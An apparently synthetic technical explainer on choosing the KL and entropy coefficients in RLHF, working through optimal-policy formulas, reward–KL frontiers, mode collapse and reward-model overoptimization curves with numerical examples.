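# Choosing the KL or entropy coefficient in RLHF: effects on reward and policy entropy

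## What the KL and entropy coefficients control

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards responses that people prefer. People compare pairs or small sets of responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to score higher with the second model. The score only approximates what people want, and optimizing it without restraint can produce high-scoring nonsense. Most RLHF runs therefore penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point, and the KL coefficient (β) sets the size of that penalty. Some runs also reward randomness, and the entropy coefficient (α) sets the size of that reward.

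In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained, which defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually a copy of the policy from the start of reinforcement learning.

### The training loop

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to imitate written demonstrations. Then come the comparisons. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The reward model reads a prompt x and a response y and outputs one number, r(x, y). For a preferred response y₁ and a rejected one y₂, its training minimizes

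loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where σ is the logistic function. The gap between two rewards is thus the log odds that a labeller prefers the first response: a gap of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 73%. This number is the proxy reward.

The policy generates responses to new prompts, the reward model scores each finished response, and an algorithm updates the policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes how developers can then collect comparisons on the new policy's samples and repeat the process. For mathematics or code, a program that checks the answer often replaces the reward model (this is called a verifiable reward), but the rest of the loop stays the same.

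Most of the work that follows updates the policy with one of two algorithms. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. For every sampled token, PPO estimates an advantage, which is how much better things went than expected at that point. The expectation comes from a value function, an extra model that predicts the reward still to come. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one, going over the same batch several times. To avoid overshooting, it tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the batch was sampled, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, with ε typically 0.2. In RLHF, the reward model's score enters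 the reward at the last token, while the KL penalty enters at every token.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops PPO's value function. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses, 64 in that paper, and computes each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four responses earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, their advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio but moves the KL term from the reward to the loss. The DeepSeekMath run used mathematics questions and a learned reward model.

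### Measuring divergence and entropy

Suppose that at one position in a response only two tokens are possible, A and B. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and after some training the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the policy's own:

KL = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.3) = 0.226 − 0.110 = 0.116 nats

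A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It isn't symmetric, and swapping the two distributions in the example, so that the reference's probabilities are the weights, gives 0.154. The version weighted by the policy's probabilities is called reverse KL. Lambert points out in *Regularization* that it grows large when the policy puts substantial probability where the reference put little.

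Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so training code estimates the KL from sampled responses. For each one, it adds up the tokens' log-probabilities under each model and takes the difference. This estimate can be negative for a single sample (token B above gives ln(0.1/0.3) = −1.10) and is noisier than some alternatives, but its average over many samples approaches the KL.

Entropy involves the policy alone. For the same example,

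H = −0.9 · ln 0.9 − 0.1 · ln 0.1 = 0.095 + 0.230 = 0.325 nats

against 0.611 for the reference and a maximum of ln 2 = 0.693 for an even split.

Training dashboards usually report policy entropy as this quantity averaged over token positions. The entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of its token entropies, so it grows with length. A policy that writes 100 tokens at 0.5 nats each has a response entropy of 50 nats. If training moves it to 400 tokens at 0.2 nats each, the per-token entropy falls by more than half, but the response entropy rises to 80 nats. KL divergence summed over a response also grows with length. An average of 0.02 nats per token is 4 nats over a 200-token response and 20 nats over a 1,000-token one, so a KL curve summed per response can climb just because responses are getting longer.

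Sampling temperature also changes the logged numbers. A temperature T divides the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, and values below 1 sharpen the distribution. At T = 0.7 the 0.9/0.1 policy becomes roughly 0.958/0.042, and its entropy drops from 0.325 to 0.173 without any change in the model's weights. With both models at T = 0.7, the KL is 0.138 instead of 0.116. If the code samples at 0.7 but computes log-probabilities at temperature 1, the average log-ratio is 0.195, which isn't a KL divergence because the samples and the log-probabilities come from different distributions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, avoided this mismatch by dividing the initial model's scores by T once, before training, and then sampling at temperature 1, so their reference policy was the sharpened model.

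### The objective, and the entropy bonus inside the KL penalty

With both coefficients in place, training maximizes

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + α · H(π)

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and E an average over prompts and the policy's own responses. Both coefficients are exchange rates. With β = 0.05 and α = 0, a policy that has moved 10 nats per response from the reference must have gained 0.5 in average reward to break even. Ziegler and colleagues supplied the middle term in the form now standard for language models. The last term is older, and Schulman and colleagues offered it as an optional part of PPO, there to ensure enough exploration, though they left it out of their own comparison of objectives on robotics tasks.

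The two terms overlap. Writing the KL as an average of log-probabilities and splitting it gives

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[−log π_ref] − E[−log π] = cross-entropy to the reference − H(π)

The cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability that the reference assigns to the policy's samples. It is low when the policy samples only tokens that are likely under the reference. The two-token case shows how the terms change as the policy changes, with the reference probabilities fixed at 0.7 and 0.3.

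| Policy (A/B) | Cross-entropy to reference | Entropy of policy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7/0.3 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9/0.1 | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| 0.5/0.5 | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| 0.3/0.7 | 0.950 | 0.611 | 0.339 |

In the second row, the policy puts more probability on the token that the reference already favoured. Its cross-entropy has fallen, and the KL is positive only because its entropy has fallen further. The third policy has moved away from the reference by becoming more random. The fourth has moved furthest, but its entropy is unchanged, so a rising KL curve does not prove that entropy is falling.

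Substituting the split into the objective gives

J = E[r(x, y)] − β · cross-entropy + (α + β) · H(π)

A run with α = 0 thus already has an entropy bonus of weight β. The total entropy weight is α + β only if both terms use the same unit. If β multiplies a KL summed over the response while α multiplies the average entropy per token, the total weight on response entropy is β + α/L for responses of L tokens, and the explicit bonus may add very little for long responses. Interpreting a codebase's default values therefore requires knowing whether it sums or averages each term.

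What the entropy half contributes is easiest to see by removing it. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a recurrent neural network to write melodies, with rewards from the rules of music theory and a fixed copy of the original network as the reference. In their simplest variant they added only the reference's log-probability to the reward, which is the cross-entropy half of the penalty. The policy that this variant learns is deterministic: it always picks the single best note, and they had to put randomness back at sampling time. With the full KL term the optimal policy is random by construction. The same happens in the table's example. If the reward is indifferent between A and B, a cross-entropy penalty alone is smallest when the policy always outputs A, whereas the KL penalty is smallest at 0.7/0.3. (The general formula for the policy that a given β aims at builds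 on this.)

The two halves of the KL penalty have different effects, so they can also have separate coefficients. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) does this in its Soft Preference Learning method, where one weight on cross-entropy controls the bias towards the reference and another on entropy controls diversity. In that paper, α is the whole weight on entropy, so the ordinary KL penalty is the case α = β, not α = 0 as in the objective above.

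An entropy bonus without any KL term is itself a divergence penalty, only with a different reference. Let U be the uniform distribution over a vocabulary of V tokens. Then

KL(π ‖ U) = ln V − H(π)

and so α · H(π) equals −α · KL(π ‖ U) plus the constant α · ln V, which has no effect on which policy is best. For the 0.9/0.1 policy the divergence from uniform is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. Jaques and colleagues made the same connection when they described maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method, as KL control with a flat prior.

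The choice of reference matters a great deal for text, because at most positions in a sentence nearly every token would be wrong. GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues trained, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and an entropy bonus pulls towards giving each of them the same probability. A KL penalty also raises entropy, but it pulls towards randomness only where the reference model was itself uncertain, so the policy can still be nearly sure of the next word in a fixed phrase.

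### What the penalty is for

Ziegler and colleagues credited the idea of the KL term to Jaques and colleagues. Two of their three reasons for including it were that it acts as an entropy bonus and that it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. A reward model trained on the reference policy's samples may give meaningless scores to text unlike those samples. They also addressed this problem by collecting new comparisons from the current policy and retraining the reward model during the run, which mattered for summarization but not for their simpler style tasks.

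Ziegler and colleagues' last reason for using the KL penalty was to keep the text coherent and on topic. In the style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, and labellers judged only whether the continuation was positive in sentiment or vividly descriptive. The reward therefore carried little information about whether the text made sense or stayed on topic. The penalty encouraged both by keeping the policy close to a model trained on books, so they called it part of the task definition.

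The coherence argument depends on what the labellers judge. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* had them judge a summary's overall quality, which already includes coherence, and gave only the other two reasons for its penalty. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* gave just one reason, to limit overoptimization of the reward model, where the proxy reward keeps rising while real quality falls. That reason is weaker when a program checks the answers, because verifiable rewards are, as Lambert says in *Lecture 10*, "much less prone to overoptimization than reward models". There seems to be no particular reason, then, to expect a β tuned for one kind of reward to suit another. An entropy coefficient can do only the first of the three jobs, because it doesn't take into account what the reference policy would have written.

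Jaques and colleagues had borrowed the penalty from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximizes its reward while staying close to a prior policy. They divided the reward by a constant c instead of multiplying the KL by β, but the trade-off is the same and c plays the role of β. Hand-written rewards are incomplete, so they wanted to correct certain faults in the melodies without overwriting what the network had learned from data. People training on human preferences today have a similar motive.

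### Divergence from the reference and divergence between updates

PPO's clipping also limits how far a policy moves, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty. The KL penalty compares the current policy with a fixed reference policy, while the ratio that PPO clips compares it with the policy that generated the latest batch, which is updated from one batch to the next.

Clipping limits the size of each update, but not the total change over many updates. For example, if a token starts at the reference's probability of 0.01 and each update multiplies its probability by 1.2, the upper limit of the usual clip range, the policy gives it a probability of about 0.95 after 25 updates. The policy's KL divergence from the reference at that position is then about 4.2 nats, treating all other tokens as a single alternative.

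Papers use the letter β for both penalties, which adds to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues tested a variant of PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty on the divergence between the old and new policies at each update. *Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) likewise writes a PPO-style objective in which β multiplies the divergence from the policy that collected the data. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured 0.82 for clipping at ε = 0.2, 0.74 for the best penalty with an automatically adjusted β, 0.72 for the best fixed β, and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. These scores compare only ways of limiting step size, so they don't show that clipping beats a KL penalty toward a pretrained reference model, which those experiments didn't have.

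GRPO's objective compares the current policy with the old policy in the clipped ratio and with the reference policy in the KL penalty, which is weighted by β. In the DeepSeekMath run, the policy was updated only once per batch. The current and old policies were still identical at that update, so the ratio was exactly 1 and clipping had no effect. Of the two restraints, only the KL penalty, with β = 0.04, affected the update.

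Lambert reports that some developers of tool-using agents have recently dropped the KL penalty toward the reference model and instead constrain the distance from the sampling policy. Their agents act over twenty or more turns, and the software that generates the samples may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains on them. As a result, drift from the sampling policy destabilizes training before drift from the reference model does.

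## What policy a given coefficient aims at

For any reference policy, reward and β, exactly one policy maximizes the KL-penalized objective, and its formula is short enough to work through by hand. The formula doesn't depend on the training algorithm, the learning rate or the length of the run, so it gives the optimal policy but not how close a run gets to it.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt x and leave out the entropy bonus for now (α = 0). Writing the KL as an average log-ratio gives

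J = E[ r(x, y) − β · ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Since r equals β · ln exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J = −β · E[ ln( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the terms in the denominator added up to 1 over all responses. They add up to some other number, Z(x), and dividing by it turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

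The objective then becomes

J = β · ln Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so π* is the unique optimum. Lambert calls it the "reward-tilted reference", which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then renormalized.

The target policy depends on the reward and β only through the ratio r/β, so a reward model whose outputs are twice as spread out needs twice the β to aim at the same policy. A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the reward. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the target policy, because Z(x) cancels it.

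Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The highest-reward response is the one the reference policy is least likely to generate.

| β | Optimal probabilities | Expected reward | KL (nats) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.44 / 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
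| 1 | 0.28 / 0.38 / 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 / 0.27 / 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.0003 / 0.02 / 0.98 | 1.98 | 2.18 | 0.10 |

Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.2 raises the reward by 0.39 and the KL by 1.12 nats, whereas moving from the reference policy to the β = 1 policy raises the reward by 0.56 and the KL by only 0.30 nats. As β approaches zero, the KL approaches ln 10 = 2.30 nats, which is the KL of a policy that always gives the third response.

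### How reward, KL and entropy respond to β

The derivatives are simpler in terms of λ = 1/β. Raising λ shifts probability towards responses with above-average reward, and the average of any quantity f(y) under π* changes at the rate Cov(f, r), its covariance with the reward. Taking f = r gives dE[r]/dλ = Var(r). The KL of the optimal policy is λ · E[r] − ln Z, and the derivative of ln Z is E[r], so dKL/dλ = λ · Var(r). Converting back to β:

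dE[r]/dβ = −Var(r)/β²

dKL/dβ = −Var(r)/β³

The variance is taken under π*, so it also changes with β. When nearly all samples earn the same reward, as at β = 0.2 in the table, lowering β further changes λ a lot but barely changes the policy.

The first rate divided by the second is β. The optimal policies for different values of β trace out the reward–KL frontier, which is the highest expected reward attainable at each level of KL, because a policy with more reward at the same KL would score higher on the objective than π*. β is therefore the slope of the frontier at the optimal policy for that β. Between the β = 1 and β = 0.5 rows, the reward rises by 0.68 per nat, which is between the two slopes, as expected. This reward is the proxy reward, and gold reward can fall along the same frontier.

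The relation also holds for averages over many prompts. With one β for the whole dataset, the slope is the same at every prompt, and the optimal policy diverges most from the reference policy on prompts where the reference policy's responses differ most in reward. If all responses to a prompt get the same score, the optimal policy does not diverge on that prompt at any β.

Entropy is less predictable. The split from the previous section gives H(π*) = −E[ln π_ref] − KL, and so

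dH/dλ = −Cov(ln π_ref, r) − λ · Var(r)

At the reference policy itself λ is zero, and only the covariance counts. If better responses tend to be less likely under the reference, as in the table, the covariance is negative and entropy rises at first. It peaks at 1.094 near β = 1.1, close to the maximum of ln 3 = 1.099, and then falls as the second term takes over. If the rewards ran the other way (2, 1, 0), the covariance would be positive and entropy would fall from the start, to 0.52 at β = 1. A smaller β doesn't always aim at a less random policy, then, although a small enough one does whenever a single response has the highest reward. (These are changes in the target as β changes. What entropy does during training is a different matter.)

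### When rewards follow a bell curve

Suppose the rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Multiplying a bell curve by exp(r/β) shifts it to the right without changing its width, and working out the shift gives

gain in expected reward = σ²/β

KL = σ²/(2β²)

Halving β doubles the gain and quadruples the KL. Eliminating β gives the frontier:

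gain = σ · √(2 · KL)

One nat buys 1.4 standard deviations of reward, and four nats buy 2.8.

Bai and colleagues (2022) observed a similar square-root relationship in real runs, where expected reward was roughly linear in √KL throughout RLHF training. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, listed this among the regularities their theory couldn't yet explain. The normal formula gives the right shape, but it's at most a partial explanation, because it describes optimal policies at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues measured successive points in training.

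The formula fails once the shifted bell curve moves beyond the rewards that the reference policy's responses can receive. In the three-response example, where σ² is 0.45, setting β = 0.2 gives a predicted expected reward of 2.75, although the highest possible reward is 2, and a predicted KL of 5.6, although the true value is 2.18. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, the formula puts the average response's reward ten standard deviations above the reference policy's mean. No reward model has been trained on text with a reward that high, and such text may not exist.

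The normal formula also fails for verifiable rewards. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and let q be the reference policy's probability of a correct answer. The optimal policy multiplies the odds of being correct by e^(1/β), and its KL from the reference is at most −ln q. For q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the normal formula predicts a gain of about one percentage point and a KL of 0.05 nats. The optimal policy is in fact correct 96% of the time, with a KL of 6.4 nats. It is doubtful that a run would reach this optimum, since it would have to sample about a thousand responses to see the first correct one.

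### Adding an entropy bonus

With α above zero, the same steps give a slightly different optimum. Grouping the terms in ln π,

J = E[ r + β · ln π_ref − (α + β) · ln π ]

so the optimal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) · exp( r(x, y)/(α+β) )

Here α multiplies the entropy of the whole response. The entropy bonus weakens the tilt towards high reward, because α + β replaces β in the exponential, and it flattens the reference policy by raising its probabilities to a power below 1. In the three-response example, adding α = 0.5 to β = 0.5 changes the optimal probabilities from 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66 to 0.17, 0.32 and 0.51. Reward falls from 1.59 to 1.34, and entropy rises from 0.82 to 1.01.

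Flattening is harmless with three sensible responses, but it can ruin the text with a real vocabulary. Suppose a response is one token long, and the reference gives the right token a probability of 0.995 and each of 50,000 wrong tokens a probability of one in ten million. Suppose also that the reward is the same for all of them. If α equals β, the exponent is 1/2. The square root of one in ten million is about 0.0003, so the wrong tokens' weights add up to about 16, compared with about 1 for the right token, and the right token's probability drops to 6%. At α = β/10 its probability is 98%, but even that loss is a problem over a response of several hundred tokens. A reward model that recognizes and penalizes nonsense would counteract some of this.

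### Matching the annotators' split of preferences

One argument for an entropy term is that the policy should reflect legitimate disagreement among people. For example, if 51% of annotators prefer response A to response B, it may be best for the policy to write A about 51% of the time. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference matching and recommend it only for prompts with no single correct answer.

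A reward model trained on comparisons already contains the preference split, since its reward gaps are log odds. A policy reproduces that split for every pair when its probabilities are proportional to exp(r). In the combined formula, this happens when β = 0 and α = 1, which removes the reference policy and leaves the reward at its original scale. Xiao and colleagues derived the same result by requiring the optimum to be proportional to exp(r) and solving for the regularizer, an unknown function R of the response's probability. The solution to the resulting differential equation is −ln π plus two terms that average to constants, so the regularizer is, on average, an entropy bonus with a coefficient of exactly 1, plus a constant.

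That coefficient depends on the reward keeping its original units. If someone divides all rewards by 3 to normalize them, the coefficient that aims at the same policy falls from 1 to 1/3.

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy matches the annotators' split on every pair only if β = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. In the 51/49 case, where the reward gap is ln(51/49) = 0.04, the optimal policy's split between A and B depends on these two conditions as follows.

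| β | Reference split (A/B) | Optimal split (A/B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50/50 | 51/49 |
| 0.1 | 50/50 | 60/40 |
| 0.01 | 50/50 | 98/2 |
| 1 | 90/10 | 90/10 |

A β below 1 exaggerates the majority preference, since it raises the annotators' odds to the power 1/β. A lopsided reference policy passes its own preference to the trained policy almost unchanged, and reference policies are usually lopsided. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model usually gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more spread out. They suspect that response length is the cause, because a response's probability shrinks roughly exponentially with its length.

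The pure entropy version fails on text for the reason the 50,000-token example suggests. Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B using PPO and a reward model fitted to a public dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. For OPT-1.3B, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely next tokens) was 2,344 with the entropy term and about 7 with the KL penalty. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 with the entropy term and 5.48 with the KL penalty. Their remedy applies the entropy term only to responses that are sufficiently likely under the reference policy, and a KL-style penalty to the rest.

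This conditional version produced readable text and came closer to the reward model's split. On Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the average KL divergence between the policy's split of a pair and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. That's still a poor match, since a policy that always chose A when the reward model was indifferent would score only 0.69. The conditional version also had lower entropy than the KL-penalized one in every reported setting, even though the method is built on an entropy term, and its responses were often twice as long. The theorem seems sound, but the policies in these runs were far from the one it describes.

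### Whether the objective itself causes mode collapse

In mode collapse, a policy's outputs narrow to a few near-identical responses even though many others would be as good. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that at common settings, the policy that maximizes the training objective is itself collapsed. Even perfect training would then produce mode collapse, which people often treat as a failure of training.

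Their argument rests on the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the optimal policy. Z(x) cancels, leaving

ln( π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) ) = ln( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

If the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and β is low, even a small difference in reward makes the optimal policy strongly favor the higher-reward response. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a commonly used value, that response is e¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴³) times as likely as the other.

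If the two rewards are equal, as for two correct answers to a mathematics problem, the second term is zero. A correct solution with a reference probability of 0.30 therefore stays 15 times as likely as one with 0.02, whatever β is. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to correct ones without changing this ratio.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which is more likely under the target policy. They are equally likely when β equals the reward gap divided by the gap in log reference probability. For the second and third responses in the table above, this is 1/ln 3 = 0.91. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the rule in a small simulation with rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, where it predicts a tie at β = 0.132. The more likely response switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

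*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states the opposite conclusion as a theorem, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It derives the same optimal policy and observes that the optimum gives every response some probability if the reference does. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion is too strong because a nonzero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³. Even in the three-response table, the first response's probability is down to 0.0003 at β = 0.2, and samples from that policy would not be diverse.

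*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* overstates its case in a different place, its definition of multimodality. It calls a policy multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability, a demanding standard that the reference policy itself may not meet. When correct answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy spreads its probability over them in the same proportions as the reference policy. If the reference policy regularly uses five ways to solve a problem, the optimal policy will too. Most people wouldn't call this collapse, because it preserves existing diversity even though it doesn't create more. The conference abstract is a little milder than the 2025 preprint, with targets "whose mass concentrate" in place of unimodal ones.

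The argument is much stronger for learned reward models, which almost never give two responses the same score. A reward gap of 0.5 means that only 62% of annotators would prefer the first response. Yet at β = 0.05, the optimal policy's odds of producing the first response rather than the second are 22,000 times the reference policy's. In this case the loss of variety is a property of the optimal policy, so no improvement in the training algorithm would prevent it.

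The main language-model experiment in the paper is harder to interpret. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a verifiable reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model favoured. But the rewards for 1 and 2 are equal, so the optimal policy keeps the starting model's ratio between them. A run that ends on the less favoured number can't be approaching that optimum. It seems more likely that training amplified chance imbalances in the sampled batches, and that a penalty with a small β was too weak to restore the starting ratio. If so, the results are evidence about how training behaves, not about which policy a given β aims at.

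Their proposed fix does act on the target. It picks the good response with the highest reference probability as an anchor, and replaces the reward of every other good response y by

r(anchor) + β · ( ln π_ref(anchor) − ln π_ref(y) )

which makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, counting rewards of 1 and above as good, the second response is the anchor and the third response's reward changes from 2 to 1 + 0.5 · ln 3 = 1.55. With this change many runs on the 1-or-2 task gave both numbers at nearly equal rates and still earned close to full reward. The results were less clear with a learned reward model. On open-ended chat prompts, Qwen3-1.7B scored higher under a second reward model that it hadn't trained on (1.45 with the fix, against 1.32 for GRPO), but the number of distinct kinds of answer rose only from 3.96 to 4.14, less than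 the standard error of either figure. The fix also discards any differences in reward above the threshold, which is fine for correct answers and questionable for essays.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing expected reward creates the pressure towards collapse, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to succeed. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that the policy's probabilities become proportional to the rewards without any penalty. β would then only set how close the policy stays to the reference. Korbak and colleagues also point out that without a penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration.

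### The optimal policy as a Bayesian posterior

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior over responses, before accounting for their quality. The factor exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. For example, if r is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

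In this reading, β sets how heavily the evidence counts relative to the prior. Since exp(r/0.5) is the square of exp(r), a β of 0.5 counts the same evidence twice, as if it came from two independent sources. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1, the split is 73/27 at β = 1 and 88/12 at β = 0.5. A small β suits someone who trusts the reward much more than the reference policy. With a correct-or-incorrect reward, as β goes to zero, the target policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct. Sampling from the reference policy and discarding wrong answers gives the same distribution.

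The Bayesian reading gives no number for β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on choosing such settings. It is mainly useful for separating two ways a run can go wrong. The posterior may be badly specified, through the reward, the reference or β. Or the posterior may be fine, but training may not have come close to it. Korbak and colleagues identify training with variational inference, a standard method of approximating posteriors. The 1-or-2 experiment looks like the second kind of failure, where changing β may not help.

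### How close real runs get

Ziegler and colleagues measured the gap between training and target directly. They needed a reward they knew exactly, so they replaced the human labellers with a classifier trained to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews, and used its log odds of "positive" as the reward. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters continued book excerpts by 24 tokens. To estimate the optimal policy's reward at a given β, they sampled many continuations from the reference policy and weighted each by exp(r/β). They repeated this for a range of β values to trace the frontier, and plotted the PPO runs against it.

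After two million sampled continuations, the number used in the main experiments, the PPO policies were well below the frontier, meaning that the optimal policy would have earned noticeably more reward at the same KL. Part of their divergence from the reference policy therefore added no reward, so too little divergence couldn't fully explain the shortfall. Longer training closed most of the gap, which suggests that PPO was slow to reach the optimum rather than unable to reach it.

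The formulas above therefore describe the end of a longer training run than most people will pay for. When a run stops earlier, its KL and reward also depend on the learning rate, the number of updates and chance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values.

Ziegler and colleagues' comparison covers only modest divergences. PPO runs with larger KL earned higher rewards, but estimating the frontier there would have taken too many reference samples. The number needed grows roughly as e^KL, which is about 22,000 per prompt at 10 nats and nearly 500 million at 20.

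## How much divergence from the reference to allow

The KL budget is the total divergence from the reference policy that a run may reach. It makes sense to choose it before β, because β doesn't by itself determine how far a run moves, and experiments tie gold reward fairly directly to KL. With a learned reward model, gold reward usually rises with KL and then falls, so a good budget is below the KL at which the decline begins.

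### The rise and fall of gold reward

Measuring this curve with human judges would take a very large number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT whose score they treated as the truth. Their main policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred, and held out 10% of the pairs for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then ran PPO against each proxy without a KL penalty and scored the policy with both that proxy and the gold model throughout training.

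The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward climbed, peaked and fell. With d = √KL, this curve fitted the gold reward well:

gold gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

The gain is the increase in gold score over the initial policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. (The paper uses α and β for a and b, which are unrelated to the entropy and KL coefficients.) The constant a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. As the proxy grew, a stayed nearly constant and b decreased smoothly.

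The derivative is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain peaks at b · d. The table uses illustrative values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, not fitted ones.

| KL (nats) | d | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| 27 | 5.2 | 1.41 |
| 55 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.48 |
| 109 | 10.4 | 1.37 |
| 200 | 14.1 | 0.99 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The curve is flat around its peak. Half the peak KL gives 95% of the best gain, and twice the peak KL gives 92%. These percentages hold for any a and b in the formula. Larger errors are much less symmetric. A tenth of the peak KL gives 68% of the best gain, while ten times the peak KL leaves the policy worse than at the start. It's therefore safer to guess low when the location of the peak is uncertain.

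The location of the peak is usually uncertain because it depends exponentially on a/b. Lowering b from 0.2 to 0.15 in the example moves the peak from 55 nats to 403. The formula also can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried two alternatives without this defect, but one extrapolated much worse and the other needed an extra parameter.

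A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. A KL limit chosen on a small policy might therefore also work for a larger one trained against the same reward model, though two policy sizes are weak evidence for that.

### Why the curves use the square root of KL

For small changes to a policy, KL grows with the square of the change, so √KL behaves like a distance. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues found the roughly straight lines mentioned earlier when they plotted reward against √KL. When they trained and evaluated different policies with the same reward models, the lines were roughly parallel.

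They also made what they called a bolder guess, that the line might be an upper bound on the reward attainable at a given KL. Such a bound exists for normally distributed rewards, and it is the σ√(2 · KL) from the previous section. Gao and colleagues also found that proxy scores eventually grew about linearly in √KL, but a straight line extrapolated them poorly. Gold reward does not stay linear in √KL for long, because the term in ln d bends the curve downwards.

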